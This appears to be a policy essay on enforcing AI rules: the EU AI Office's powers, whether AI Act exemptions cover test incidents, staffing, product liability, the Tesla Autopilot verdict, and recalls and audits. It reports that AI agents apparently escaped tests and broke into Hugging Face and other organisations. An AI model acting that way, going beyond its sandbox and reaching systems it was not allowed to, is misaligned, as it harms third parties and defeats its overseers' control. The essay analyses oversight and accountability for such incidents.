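Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Under its procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, it can seek access to a model's weights, source code and the computers that host it. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding of a violation. It has five years after a violation to impose a fine.

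Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, before these powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and with Anthropic about the three organisations its models had got into during tests. The Commission first used the powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

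Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has so far confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

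Whether the Act covers these incidents depends largely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that an agent doesn't enter service by escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions from a Euronews report, in which the Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

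The virus comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but a weaker argument that Article 2(8) already contains one. The exclusion depends on whether the company has released the model or put it into service, not on how much damage a test does. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

The Commission has better arguments. One of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes, so its developer had to secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer's duty to manage risks could therefore cover tests it ran before release,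 at least for a model it later sells.

A third argument is that the exclusion ends when a company starts using a system itself, even if it never sells it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The Commission's FAQ similarly counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Both readings are plausible, but the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to the provider's own use "in the Union", and American laboratories do much of their internal work elsewhere.

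A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo contrasts this with research aimed at developing a product, and suggests borrowing the distinction from EU chemicals law, which considers the purpose and scale of the work. Under that approach, a small model built to study deception would count as scientific research, but tests to prepare a commercial model for release probably wouldn't. The distinction is blurry because a discovery about how models work may later improve a product.

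The Commission's case therefore looks reasonable for the released model but doubtful for a purely internal one, and any formal decision could end up in court. A research exemption makes sense while experiments stay in the laboratory, but it does little to justify keeping an escape secret. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, and notes that aviation's independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. A duty to report any test that reaches systems outside the company would be a very small burden on careful companies.

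Other laws apply in the meantime. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies and that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

### Who does the checking

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the whole office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources didn't match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

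Hiring more experts is difficult because companies compete for the same people. The Commission plans to rely on outside scientists and specialist AI safety firms, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It has a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider whether the evaluator has had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. This rule protects independence but may shrink an already small pool, because firms that test advanced models often work for the companies that make them.

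A small staff also has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement shouldn't be "headline-driven" or deal only with cyberattacks and loss of control. Her warning is fair, because an escaped agent attracts attention, while thousands of people whom software has wrongly rejected for jobs may never make the news.

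National and local authorities will handle many of these everyday cases, and their expertise varies. New York City's consumer agency checked 32 companies under the city's hiring law and found one that hadn't complied. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and reported at least 17 possible violations in December 2025. The city's weak results therefore came partly from how it checked companies, as well as from the wording of the law.

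### Liability as a second line of defence

If a regulator misses a failure, the victim may still sue. Victims have a strong reason to investigate, but they face the same problems of attribution and proof as the regulator, with less money and no inspection powers.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI did unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

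The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It counts software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

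The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. If the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

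It remains liable for defects caused by its own updates. It also can't contract out of its liability to victims, so a disclaimer like the one Doctronic first used in Utah would have no effect on a victim's claim.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi could use it, and so could a patient harmed by a faulty renewal. The rejected job applicant couldn't, because a lost salary by itself doesn't count as damage. Neither could a company whose invoice agent paid a fraudster, since only natural persons can claim. The applicant and the company have to rely on contracts, discrimination law or national rules on negligence.

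American courts have gone further in sharing blame between a manufacturer and a human supervisor. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to find it while Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, was on. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

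Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The victims' side argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

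The jury's split of responsibility is close to the fairer rule for moral crumple zones, under which each party answers for what it controls. The case also shows how much liability claims depend on records. For years Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, until an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Few victims could pay for such an expert or wait six years for a verdict, so liability can only supplement inspection.

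### What has worked

Mandatory reporting makes enforcement easier because failing to report is itself an offence. When Cruise's crash reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, NHTSA could penalise the omission without proving that the car was defective. A similar rule for AI agents would work best for events that are easy to recognise, such as an unauthorised payment or access to a third party's system.

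Recorders help because they preserve evidence before anyone knows it matters. The Cruise taxi's video showed the dragging, and the Tesla's computer still held its data years after the crash. The UN's new rules for automated driving require recorders and in-service monitoring. An equivalent recorder for office agents would save the inputs, the tools used and the software version, preferably somewhere the company can't edit them.

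Recalls have helped too, although regulators need to check the results, as Waymo's construction-zone recall showed. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a crash. A month later, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Crashes continued, and within months the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Providers can correct agents that run on their own servers just as quickly, but they can't correct downloaded copies this way.

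Outside audits are useful when the auditor has full access. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents for its report on Cruise, and an engineering firm found the technical cause. Cruise paid for this work, but it had already lost its permits and needed a report credible enough to regain the regulators' trust. Auditors have a weaker position before anything has gone wrong. The problems with delegated certification at Boeing are a reason to let the regulator choose the auditor, or at least see the evidence behind the audit.

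Regulators also need a named entity to act against. California could stop Cruise's driverless cars because a single company held the permits, whatever caused the crash. For the recruitment agent, the law could hold the employer responsible to the authorities. The employer could then recover the cost from the model maker or agent builder if either was at fault. Large employers could negotiate contracts that make this possible, but small ones often have to accept the supplier's terms, so the law would also need to give them a right to the supplier's logs.
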